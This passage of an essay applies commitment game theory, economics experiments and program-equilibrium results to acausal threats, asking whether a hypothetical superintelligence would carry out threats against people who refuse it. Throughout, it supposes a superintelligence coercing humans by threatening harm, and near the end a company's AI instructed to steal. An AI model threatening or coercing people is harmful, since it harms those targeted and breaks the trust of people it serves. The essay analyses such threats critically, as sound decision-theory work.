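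The general version of Bagwell's result also explains why ε = 0 is special. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) states that the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the game in which both players move at once, provided that the follower has a single best reply to each choice. In the market example, the leader loses by keeping its commitment, because once the follower has given way, a large output earns 2 and a moderate one would earn 3. The simultaneous game therefore has no equilibrium with a large output, so the noisy game has no pure one. A threatener whose target complies gives up only ε by staying committed. If ε is zero, "always committed" and "always comply" form an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and noise doesn't remove it.

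Bagwell's reasoning also requires that a committed leader can look uncommitted. If α were exactly 1, the model would never mistake a committed threatener for a bluffer, so a target that got the verdict "bluffer" would know it was correct and could safely refuse. Suppose that α = 1, β = 0.9 and ε = 1. The model then mistakes nine out of ten bluffers for committed threateners, but the threatener still does better by always committing, which gets it 49, than by bluffing, which gets it 45. In this respect, mistaking committed threateners for bluffers damages a threat more than the opposite mistake does.

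### Noise and a threat to fight

*Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) studies a case closer to a threat than Bagwell's, where the leader doesn't threaten anyone. A monopolist owns shops in several towns, and in each town in turn, a different rival decides whether to open a shop. The monopolist would like rivals to expect a price war, but a price war costs more than sharing the market. Reinhard Selten had shown that backward induction predicts no price wars, even in the early towns, where a reputation for toughness seems most useful. This is known as the chain store paradox.

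David Kreps and Robert Wilson had offered a solution in 1982. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the monopolist is predisposed to fight, an ordinary monopolist gains by acting as if it were, and rivals stay out until near the end of the game. Adolph and Wolfstetter asked where the predisposition would come from. They supposed that the monopolist has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan, and that if it can, it picks the plan that benefits it most. In their model, rivals see the plan but have a small chance of mistaking it for any other.

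Under these assumptions the threat fails completely. Suppose a rival would gain 0.3 if the monopolist shared the market and lose 0.7 if it fought, so the rival enters if the chance of a fight is below 30%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the monopolist could bind itself to a plan. In the last town where it plans to fight, the rival still thinks there is only a 10% chance that the monopolist is bound, because an unbound one would have announced the same plan and behaved the same way until then. An unbound monopolist won't fight there, as it has nobody left to deter. The rival therefore enters, and a bound monopolist has to fight at a loss. It would have done better to leave that town out of its plan. The same reasoning applies to the town that is now last in the plan, and so on until the plan contains no fighting. Rivals enter every town, and the monopolist never fights.

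The noise matters because it stops rivals from learning anything from the plan they see. They already expect a particular plan, so they attribute any other plan to error. In this case the monopolist can give up its commitment even when ε is zero. Rivals test the threat because they expect that most monopolists aren't bound, and the bound monopolist then has to pay for the fight.

Adolph and Wolfstetter excluded plans that leave some choices to chance. They acknowledge that allowing such plans might restore the value of commitment, as it does in Bagwell's example.

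### Commitment restored by chance

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. They showed that, under certain conditions, a game with slight noise also has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps almost all of its advantage, and that the outcome approaches that of perfect observation as the noise goes to zero. Turocy (2016) notes in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* that Bagwell had noticed such an equilibrium in his own example, though Bagwell emphasised the pure one.

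In Oechssler and Schlag's version, if the follower's information is wrong 1% of the time, the leader chooses the large output 99% of the time in the mixed equilibrium that favours it. The follower gives way whenever it sees a large output, and about 49% of the time when it sees a moderate one. The leader's average payoff is 1.99, compared with 2 under perfect observation and 1 without commitment. At an error rate of 10%, the average is about 1.88.

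The equilibrium in which the threatener is committed half the time has the same structure. The leader sometimes chooses a moderate output, so the follower can believe a report of one, just as the target can believe the verdict "bluffer" because the threatener sometimes bluffs. The follower then sometimes refuses to give way, which makes commitment worthwhile.

A threat can survive much more noise than the leader's advantage can. In the market example, the favourable equilibrium disappears when the error rate goes above 25%. In the running example with ε = 1, a threat can work as long as each kind of error is less frequent than about 47%, which is little better than guessing. The difference arises because the threatener gives up only 1 out of 50 when its threat succeeds, whereas the leader gives up a third of what it could have had each time its commitment works.

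Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended this kind of result to any number of leaders and followers. They found that at least one outcome that respects the order of moves in the noiseless game is almost always the limit of equilibria of the noisy game as the noise shrinks to zero. The result depends on the payoffs having no special coincidences, such as exact ties. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of markets in which the result fails, because the value of a commitment depends on prices that others choose from a continuous range.

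### Which equilibrium to expect

None of this determines which equilibrium the players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a method for choosing between equilibria, and it picks the one that favours the leader. Adolph and Wolfstetter call the method unusual because it rejects a strict equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by changing only its own strategy. Players in a mixed equilibrium have no such incentive to keep their strategies, since each is indifferent between the choices it randomises over. In the threat model, the equilibrium in which every target refuses is strict, unlike the one in which threats work.

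Oechssler and Schlag asked instead which equilibrium players would learn to play. They compared several processes in which populations of leaders and followers adjust their choices over time:

- In one group of processes, choices that have been paying well gradually become more common. Populations that start near the outcome without commitment settle there, and this remains true for a substantial range of starting points even as the noise vanishes. In the most widely used of these processes, populations near the equilibrium that favours the leader circle around it without reaching it.
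- In another group, the populations are finite and players occasionally choose at random. If such random choices are rare enough, and each population is larger than 1 divided by the error rate (100 players for an error rate of 1%), the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome without commitment.
- In the last process, each player who reconsiders makes the best reply to the exact mix of choices in the other population. Only this one favours the leader. As the noise vanishes, almost every starting point leads to the equilibrium with commitment.

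Oechssler and Schlag considered the last process somewhat unrealistic, because it requires players to know exactly how everyone on the other side is behaving. A superintelligence might come closer than a firm to having that knowledge, but its targets would need it too.

The threat model illustrates this circling. When nearly all threateners are committed, targets comply whatever the verdict, so bluffers do better than committed threateners. As bluffers become more common, targets start to refuse after the verdict "bluffer", which makes commitment worthwhile again. If bluffers become so common that targets refuse even after the verdict "committed", the population can end up with every target refusing. These shifts require repeated encounters. In a single encounter with a superintelligence, the outcome depends on what each side expects beforehand.

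### Experiments on imperfectly observed commitment

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 students at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. The students played a market game like the one above for small sums of money. A leader who chose the large output got 4.80 marks if the follower gave way and 1.60 if not. A leader who chose the moderate output got 6.40 and 3.20 in the same two cases. In each of three treatments, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, and nobody met the same opponent twice.

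In one treatment, followers saw the leader's choice. In the other two, the leader wrote the choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside before sealing the envelope. The report had a 1% chance of being false in one of these treatments and a 10% chance in the other. Followers made their choices before opening the envelope. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with a 10% chance of a false report.

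| Treatment | Leaders choosing the large output, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% noise, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% noise, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% noise, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

If players had learned Bagwell's pure equilibrium, the leaders would have moved towards the moderate output, but in all the noisy treatments they moved away from it. The first round with 10% noise fits Bagwell better, since most leaders didn't yet try to use their advantage. In the ten-round session, the same two people made all the moderate choices in the last three rounds, and they said afterwards that they thought that choice was less risky.

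The followers' behaviour explains most of this. In the noisy treatments, they gave way in 196 of the 212 cases in which the envelope reported a large output. They treated the report as if it were the choice itself, and the leaders learned to rely on that. Huck and Müller think the experienced players may have reached the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured. The evidence for this is weaker, because the equilibrium's most distinctive prediction is how followers would respond to a report of a moderate output, and they rarely saw one once most leaders had stopped choosing moderate outputs.

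The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. But too much noise can still make commitment ineffective. According to *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006), play in the published experiment converged to the outcome without commitment when the noise was high.

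In an experiment by Fischer and colleagues, 60 participants in five groups of 12 played 60 rounds in fixed roles. The first player demanded a share of 100 points. With a known probability w, the second player saw the demand and could accept it or leave both with nothing. Otherwise the second player saw nothing and made a demand too, and both got what they had asked for if the total was at most 100, and nothing if it was more. The theory they used predicts that the first player will demand 100/(2 − w).

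| Chance that the demand is seen | Predicted demand | Average demand | Rejected when seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 0 of 39 |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 1 of 112 |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 38 of 336 |
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 90 of 407 |

The first player asked for more when the second was more likely to see the demand, but far less than predicted. When the chance of seeing it was 90% but the second player did not see it, the two demands added up to more than 100 in 21 of 49 cases. Many second players still asked for about half, although they knew that the first player had probably been counting on the demand being seen.

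These experiments are only indirect evidence about threats. The participants knew the error rates, which the experimenters had set, and could learn from one round to the next. A target trying to predict a superintelligence might have neither advantage. The leaders also committed to a move, not to harming someone who refused. The experiments show that some people refuse to give way to a commitment they have seen, at their own expense. In Huck and Müller's treatment without noise, followers refused in about 10% of the cases where the leader had chosen the large output. Fischer's participants rejected 22% of the demands they saw when the chance of seeing them was 90%. At either refusal rate, a threatener in the running example would still clearly gain from making threats, but Armstrong's baron, who needs compliance more than about 91% of the time, would not.

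## Whether a weaker mind can model a stronger one

The threat model took the error rates α and β as given. A real target would have to obtain a model of the threatener, and might be far less capable than the threatener. But the target only needs to know whether the superintelligence would follow through after a refusal, not predict most of what it does.

Standard theories of rational choice offer little help. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that these theories require an agent to be larger than its environment and tend not to cover reasoning about oneself. A human target would have to model a superintelligence larger than themselves, which might also be modelling them.

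### Simulations inside simulations

If Bob's response to a refusal is a fixed rule, Alice can learn it by running the relevant part of his code once. This can fail when each agent's choice depends on the other's. Suppose Bob commits himself only if Alice would comply, and Alice complies only if Bob is committed. Alice runs Bob's code, which runs hers, which runs his again, and so on, so neither program ever gives an answer.

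Caspar Oesterheld published a repair in 2019. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain it using a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates outright with a small probability ε (unrelated to the ε in the threat model). With probability 1 − ε, it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain stops. Every program in the chain then copies it, so both players cooperate.

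If ε is 5%, a chain contains 19 simulations on average, and fewer than 1% of chains reach 100. A program that always defects gains little from the 5% of cases in which its opponent cooperates outright. With the payoffs from the earlier example of two copies, it averages $1.70, while a program that cooperates gets $10.

As an illustration, applying this method to a threat gives a less agreeable result, because the two sides want the chain of simulations to end differently. Suppose the target sometimes refuses outright, and otherwise simulates the threatener and complies only if the simulated threatener is committed. The threatener sometimes commits outright, and otherwise simulates the target and commits only if the simulated target complies. Each side randomizes independently.

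| Target refuses outright | Threatener commits outright | Target complies | Target refuses a committed threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 49% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 83% | 14% |
| 5% | 1% | 16% | 14% |
| 100% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Both programs always finish running, but that doesn't determine which one gives way. The program that more often acts without looking at the other gets its way more often. When both do this equally often, the worst outcome for both happens about a quarter of the time.

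With more than two players, the chain of simulations may never stop. A program that simulates each of two opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is 5%, that is 1.9 simulations, each of which starts another 1.9 on average, so the tenth level contains about 613. A target facing several rival threateners would have this problem.

Cooper et al. prevent endless simulation by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε and treats the count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates the other programs with the start of the sequence removed, which puts them at earlier positions. The positions can only fall, so the process ends. A program can't determine how many positions come after its own, so it can't determine whether it is inside a simulation.

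Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Moshe Tennenholtz proved a similar result in 2004 for programs that compare each other's text, and his also covers outcomes that give a player exactly that minimum. As with the conditional plans discussed earlier, the possible outcomes include both compliance and an unpunished refusal, so transparency between programs doesn't favour either outcome.

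A program can simulate its opponent without understanding it, which is an advantage when the opponent is a large neural network that nobody can interpret. But the program must be able to run the opponent. A human target can't run a superintelligence, so the human has to predict it using a method that takes less computation.

### Prediction by proof

A program can compare its opponent's code with its own, which takes little computation, then cooperate if the two are identical and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program will cooperate, but two slightly different versions of it will defect against each other.

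A program called FairBot does better. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. The notation □x means "the system can prove x", where the system is a standard set of axioms such as those of arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove "□x → x" (if x is provable, then x is true), it can also prove x.

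Let x be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If x is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and x is true. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system, so the system proves □x → x. By Löb's theorem, it also proves x. Both FairBots therefore find their proofs and cooperate without running each other.

This version of FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. In 2019, Critch published a version of the theorem for programs that stop searching at a fixed proof length. Two of these bounded FairBots also cooperate if the limit is large enough. Each can find a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate, even though that depends on the result of the other's whole search. If the axioms are sound, a bounded FairBot won't cooperate with a program that defects, because no proof of that program's cooperation exists.

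Critch also recommends a simpler result called Payor's lemma. It concerns a statement x that comes true whenever the system can prove that □x would lead to x. From that assumption, x follows in six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which holds whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x can be extended, by line 1, to a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
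5. □(□x → x), because the system has just proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

These results are why Critch thinks distant civilisations would rely more on arguments and proofs than on simulations. Proofs do avoid the endless regress, but even a short proof can take a very long time to find. One reader of his essay objected that searching for proofs is intractable, and that nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond FairBots in a prisoner's dilemma. Another thought agents would probably also run some simulations, because relying on any one method brings diminishing returns.

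The same logic applies to threats. Suppose the threatener commits if and only if it can prove that the target will comply, and the target complies if and only if it can prove that the threatener is committed. These rules have the same form as those of the two FairBots, so both proofs exist and the threat succeeds. Now suppose instead that the threatener commits unless it can prove that the target will refuse, and the target complies unless it can prove that the threatener isn't committed. Refusing and not committing now play the role that cooperation played for the FairBots, so the target refuses and the threatener doesn't commit.

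Oddly, the target that demands proof before complying ends up complying, and the one that complies by default ends up refusing. Löb's theorem shows what follows from a pair of rules, but not which rules a rational agent would adopt. If the target refuses without looking for proofs, the first threatener finds no proof of compliance and doesn't commit.

Proofs about threats face a further difficulty, because a successful threat concerns something that never happens. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the underlying problem, which is that in logic a false premise implies anything. Its example is a program that always outputs "Low", in a setting where "High" scores 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. The program provably never outputs "Med", so one can prove that if it did, it would get 3. A method that chooses policies by looking for such proofs may therefore pick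 "Med" as the best.

If a target provably always complies, one can prove both "if the target refuses, the threatener harms it" and "if the target refuses, the threatener does nothing", because the target never refuses. The target can avoid this problem by running the threatener's code with "refused" as the input, but only if it has the code.

### What the target can read

All these results assume that each side can read the other's source code. Even with the code, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will output, which is partly why Cooper and colleagues turned to simulation. A person considering a threat from a superintelligence that doesn't yet exist has no code to read.

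Observing behaviour is a poor way to learn how an agent decides. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* cites research in machine learning and decision theory on how an agent's behaviour can leave its beliefs and preferences undetermined. Threats make this problem worse because a committed threatener and a bluffer behave the same way until a target refuses, so a record of targets complying can't distinguish them, and for a future superintelligence there are no past encounters to study.

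The target might instead know something about how the superintelligence started. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem shows how much this knowledge can reveal. A researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The system can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, so the researcher has to predict a system that may no longer match that code.

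If the system began with causal decision theory, the prediction is easy. The researcher's forecast comes from the old code, so the system can't change the forecast by modifying itself now. It therefore sees no benefit in making itself refuse, so it pays.

The same reasoning works for a target. Someone who knew that a future superintelligence would start with causal decision theory could infer that it would leave alone anyone who had made their prediction before it existed. They wouldn't have to understand anything else about it, however much more capable it became. In this case a weak mind can predict a strong one, but it predicts that no harm will follow. The prediction also depends on knowing which theory the superintelligence starts with, and nobody knows that about a system that hasn't been designed.

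### When the stronger agent sees through the weaker

The most direct evidence that a weak predictor can forecast a stronger agent comes from a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits the idea to Gary Drescher and a formal version to Vladimir Slepnev. In this variant, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out the predictor's forecast before choosing.

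Once the agent knows the forecast, it knows what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee that the agent will discover any forecast and take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to work out the forecast might have taken only the opaque box and found $1,000,000 in it.

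*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two versions in which both sides search for proofs. One side uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), which describe the whole numbers. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory (ZFC), which can prove that PA never proves anything false, but it has less computing power and searches only for proofs up to a fixed length.

| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
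|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | Proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent can prove that the predictor's forecast will match whatever it does. It can then prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box. In the second, the agent can trace the predictor's search step by step and see the forecast, but PA can't prove that ZFC is reliable, so the agent treats the forecast as a fixed fact unconnected to its choice. A commenter pointed out that taking both boxes is defensible here, since the agent doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are even consistent. The agent's problem is therefore not only computing power but also a lack of grounds for trusting the predictor.

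After a refusal, a threatening superintelligence would be in much the same position as the agent. It could examine all of the target's reasoning and see what the target had predicted. If it treated that prediction as fixed, it would save 5 by dropping the threat. Like the weak predictor, the target could foresee this without simulating anything, and refuse. The superintelligence would then have lost credibility because it understood the target so well. To follow through, it would need to regard the target's prediction as depending on its own policy, but it has little reason to do so if the target guesses from general principles.

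Slepnev described a game in which the weaker side profits more obviously. A human and a superintelligence each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows only that the superintelligence is an excellent predictor, so the human writes 9, expecting it to foresee this and write 1. Soares and Fallenstein show that an updateless agent that chooses by looking for proofs does write 1, and they find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

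One participant in an early discussion of these problems thought they showed nothing surprising. The participant argued that if the problem stipulates that the human writes 9, the human might as well be a rock with "9" painted on it, and nobody can outwit a rock. Dai replied that, unlike a rock, the human chooses 9 by reasoning about the opponent and might write something else against a different one. He thought the apparent remedy was for the stronger agent to choose its policy without using what it could infer about the weaker one. More than a decade after Slepnev listed the problem, Dai still regarded it as unsolved, because nobody knew how to build such an agent without causing other difficulties.

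*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a simple version of this remedy, in which an agent makes its own commitment before simulating the other side. The author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and no longer claims that the remedy makes it easy to resist influence through prediction.

Yudkowsky distrusts this line of reasoning, especially when it concludes that the computationally weaker agent should win. He invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other had to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends the same doubt here. Under his proposed rule for unfair demands, a superintelligence facing a human who writes 9 would write 1 slightly less than five times out of nine and 5 otherwise. The human would then average slightly under $5, less than they would get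 by writing 5.

His doubt is unproven, but it gives some reason to question the simple picture of a human who defeats a superintelligence by being predictable. It doesn't count against refusing threats, because the human who writes 9 is trying to take more than a fair share, whereas a target that refuses ends up with 0, which is what it would have had if nobody had threatened it.

A weak target can foresee the superintelligence's choice in this way if the superintelligence chooses the best response to whatever it finds, as the consequentialists in *The Commitment Races problem* do. A superintelligence that followed a rule nobody has yet thought of would be much harder to predict by general reasoning, even if the rule were simple.

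### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A weaker mind can be confident about some things a stronger one will do and ignorant of others. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* illustrates this with Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays better than any human. A person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. Similarly, as an AI becomes more capable, people can foresee less of what it will do but be more confident that it will get what it wants.

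Someone can know who will win a chess game without knowing the moves, even though the rules are fully known and, together with the moves, determine the winner. This is possible because no player, including Stockfish, can work out everything the rules imply. A player who is surprised by a strong program's move learns something about the game that the program had already taken into account.

A chess player can predict that Stockfish will win, but not whether it will give up a knight to do so, because it might have a better way. If a superintelligence valued harming refusers for its own sake, its target could predict the harm as easily as the player predicts Stockfish's victory. But in the arguments for acausal threats, harm is only a means of getting compliance, so the target can't be sure of it. The superintelligence might prefer bluffing, persuasion or something its targets haven't thought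 of.

A target therefore can't tell whether a threat is real just by predicting that the superintelligence will succeed. The target should expect whichever of following through or bluffing better serves the superintelligence's goals. The bluffing argument and the argument for a real threat both assume that the superintelligence gets what it wants. They differ on whether the target's choice depends on what the superintelligence would do after a refusal, and knowing that the superintelligence is very capable doesn't settle this.

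People who play Stockfish also have a lot of evidence about how it plays. They can look up its past games, and a strong player can work out afterwards why a surprising move was good. Nobody has such evidence about superintelligences.

### Running an argument and ignoring it

Horosphere's April 2026 defence relies on a short argument for following through, which a human can understand without modelling the rest of the superintelligence. The dispute is over whether a superintelligence could go through that argument as a human would and then ignore its conclusion.

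Horosphere accepts that an agent following evidential decision theory might do this in an isolated part of its mind, but denies that it works under logical decision theories unless the human reasoned badly. Horosphere supports this with two further suggestions:

- Isolating the argument works only on people who don't realise that it is isolated. Someone who sees that the isolated thought doesn't control the superintelligence's behaviour has no reason to fear it.
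- A superintelligence might be unable to consider such a simple idea at all without its thought being logically connected to a human's thought of the same idea.

The first suggestion is true, but it doesn't support the threat. If people realise that the superintelligence can isolate the argument, they stop complying and the bluff fails. This failure gives the superintelligence no reason to follow through instead of bluffing, because people who can't see inside it would ignore a committed threatener for the same reason.

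The second may also be true, but even if a person's thought is connected to a stronger mind's thought, it may not be connected to what that mind does. The chess engine Stockfish examines huge numbers of moves it never plays. A human who finds one of these moves has shared part of its search, and might even describe that part correctly, without knowing what it will play.

The short argument also has a gap in its first step, that people who foresee the policy will help the superintelligence. This assumes that their prediction depends on what the superintelligence chooses, but someone who relies on a general argument would predict harm even if every superintelligence bluffed. In the threat model, α and β are then both 1, so commitment brings no extra compliance.

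Suppose 1,000 people reach the conclusion, and 300 of them comply. With the payoffs of the running example, a superintelligence that ignores the argument gets 300 × 50 = 15,000. One that acts on it also harms the other 700 people and loses 5 for each, so it gets 11,500. To make up the difference, at least 64 more people would have to comply because they could tell that the superintelligence followed through, and the argument gives them no way to tell.

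A superintelligence that checked the argument would notice this gap and reject the conclusion. This is consistent with Horosphere's claim about logical decision theories, that if the superintelligence ignores the result, the human must have made a mistake. Here, the human's mistake was assuming that the prediction depended on the superintelligence's choice.

The human could try to close the gap with another step, reasoning that the superintelligence will foresee that it could discard the argument, see that the threat fails if it does, and therefore keep to it. But the superintelligence can follow that step and ignore it too. Every further step has the same weakness, much like the regress of nested simulations, and stopping at one step doesn't make the superintelligence stop there. Two copies of one program avoid this problem because they share everything that determines their choices, including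 whatever happens after the argument ends.

Horosphere compares recognising threats to discovering the norms that Critch expects distant civilisations to share. If agents can discover such norms by simple reasoning, without detailed models of one another, perhaps they can recognise threats the same way. The parallel fails when an agent decides whether to act on its conclusion. An agent that benefits from a norm may have a lasting reason to keep it, while a threatener whose target has refused gains 5 by dropping the threat. The target therefore needs much better evidence about the threatener than an agent following a widely useful norm needs about the others.

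Horosphere also concedes that the answer "yes, follow through" would confirm itself, but that "no" might too. The same thing happened with the two pairs of proof-searching rules, where one pair led to a successful threat and the other to a refusal. If both answers are consistent, a human who finds that "yes" is consistent has no evidence that the superintelligence will reach it rather than "no".

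Logical decision theories don't yet settle whether the human's reasoning and the superintelligence's count as the same procedure. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm when it is written in another programming language or disguised. The two sides' choices may also match only some of the time, but the calculation is easy if the agent knows how often. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent whose opponent matches its choice 80% of the time averages 1.6 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting. But nobody knows how to derive that percentage from a description of a human mind and a superintelligence.

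Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, which avoids the mathematically false supposition that its algorithm gives a different output. This makes sense because agents of either kind could exist. In the case of a threat, the question is whether people would have predicted something different if the superintelligence were the kind that leaves refusers alone. People who rely only on the short argument would have made the same prediction, because they would have gone through the same argument either way.

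Horosphere's answer would hold for a superintelligence that chose by the short argument alone. Any other kind could depart from that argument. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* notes that if a predictor can't model some process inside an agent, the agent can use that process to make choices that defeat the prediction. Humans would be unable to model almost every process inside a superintelligence. To make its threat credible to people, it would have to show them that none of those processes could change what it does after they refuse, and it can't show them anything before it exists.

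## Whether the target gains by looking

A target that could model the threatener accurately might still do better not to. Commitment helps the threatener only if the target learns of it, so a target that never looks gives the threatener no reason to commit. Yudkowsky's warning against thinking about blackmailers in "sufficient detail" relies on the same idea.

### Threats that nobody receives

Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat can't work on someone who doesn't receive it. A parent's threat has no effect on a child who is crying too loudly to hear it. Criminals can't intimidate a witness into lying if the police hold him where nobody can tell him what to say, even if he can guess what the criminals would do to him. A kidnapper needs someone to read the ransom demand, so Schelling suggested in *An Essay on Bargaining* a law that would confine a victim's friends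 and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, though he admitted it might be impractical.

People can also arrange not to receive a threat. A driver who wants to push through a busy junction avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic. The policeman has to ticket a driver who has plainly seen the signal and ignored it, but he has little reason to stop one who hasn't seen it and merely seems stupid. Similarly, a government can send negotiators authorized to discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars, so that the other side can't bring in a threat about something else.

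This defence works only if the threatener knows the threat won't get through. Otherwise he may commit himself to the threat, be refused and have to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. Schelling thought that soldiers facing a riot should avoid eye contact and not react to jeers, so that the crowd can see its threats aren't reaching them.

A target refuses to receive an acausal threat by not predicting the threatener. A superintelligence that predicted its targets well would presumably know which of them had predicted it.

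### The Commitment Game

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can give up c units of payoff to learn what the other will do before choosing its own move. They had in mind AI agents whose source code others can run. In their Commitment Game, the player who can look chooses a row and the other player chooses a column. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

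| | Other player: L | Other player: R |
|---|---|---|
| Looker: U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Looker: D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that looking is impossible. The other player chooses L, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the looker does. The looker expects this and chooses D, so the looker gets 2 and the other player gets 1.

Now suppose that the looker always looks. If the other player chooses L, the looker replies with D, and the other player gets 1. If the other player chooses R, the looker replies with U, and the other player gets 2. The other player therefore chooses R, and the looker gets 1 instead of 2. The ability to look has effectively let the other player commit.

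The looker could try to avoid this loss by not looking. If looking is free, (2, 1) is still an equilibrium, but it doesn't survive small mistakes. If there is any chance that the other player has chosen R by accident, the looker does better to look than to choose D blindly, and if the other player expects the looker to look, it will choose R on purpose. If someone paid the looker to look, (2, 1) would no longer be an equilibrium. The ability to look can therefore hurt its owner even when using it is free and voluntary.

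### The same game with a threat

The running example has the same structure. As before, being committed reduces the threatener's payoff by 1, whether or not the target complies. The target's payoff comes first here.

| | Threatener committed | Threatener bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | −10, 49 | −10, 50 |
| Target refuses | −100, −6 | 0, 0 |

If the target can't look, bluffing is better for the threatener whatever the target does, so the target refuses and both get 0. If the target always looks and makes its best reply, the threatener commits itself and the target complies, which leaves the target with −10 and the threatener with 49.

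If the target can look at a cost of 1, there are three equilibria.

| | Threatener is committed | Target looks | Target otherwise | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat usually works | 90% | 2% | Complies | −10 | 49 |
| Threat rarely works | 1.1% | 10.9% | Refuses | −1.1 | 0 |
| Threat fails | Never | Never | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

The target does best in the equilibrium where it never looks. But if it takes the threatener's behaviour as given, looking is worthwhile whenever it thinks the chance of commitment is between 1.1% and 90%. Without looking, it should refuse if the chance is lower and comply if it is higher. Even a slightly worried target therefore has a good reason to look, which gives a threatener that foresees this a reason to commit.

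The target would be safer if looking reduced its payoff by more. The information never adds more than 9 to that payoff, so if looking subtracts more than 9, the target never looks, and the threat fails in the only remaining equilibrium.

### What looking is worth

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if a player looks only some of the time, the information must be worth exactly c, the cost of looking, because the player would always look if it were worth more and never look if it were worth less. When c is positive, always looking is usually unstable, because the other player would settle on its best commitment and looking would then reveal nothing new.

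In the first equilibrium in the table, a target that complies without looking loses 10. A target that looks finds a bluffer 10% of the time and avoids that loss, which saves it 1 on average. Looking itself causes a loss of 1, so the target gains nothing on average by doing it.

The target also doesn't look more often when looking reduces its payoff by less. It looks 2% of the time for any reduction between 0 and 9, because that rate makes the threatener indifferent between being committed and bluffing. Instead, the threatener is committed more often. If the reduction falls from 1 to 0.1, the threatener is committed 99% of the time instead of 90%, and the target still gets −10.

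If information is worth only what it costs, being able to look can help or harm the looker only by changing what the other player does. It harms the target of the threat, because the chance that the target will look gives the threatener a reason to become committed. In another of the paper's examples, it helps the looker by making theft less likely. Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company gain $25,000 each, but the company could instruct it to steal everything. If she can't inspect the AI, she expects it to steal and refuses the offer. If she can inspect it for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times out of six and the company makes it steal only 7% of the time. She then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

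When one player's gain is always the other's loss, the ability to look can't hurt the looker. A threat is different because both sides lose if the threatener follows through. In games like Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, looking destroys the equilibrium that favours the looker, but it may still help a looker who would otherwise have crashed.

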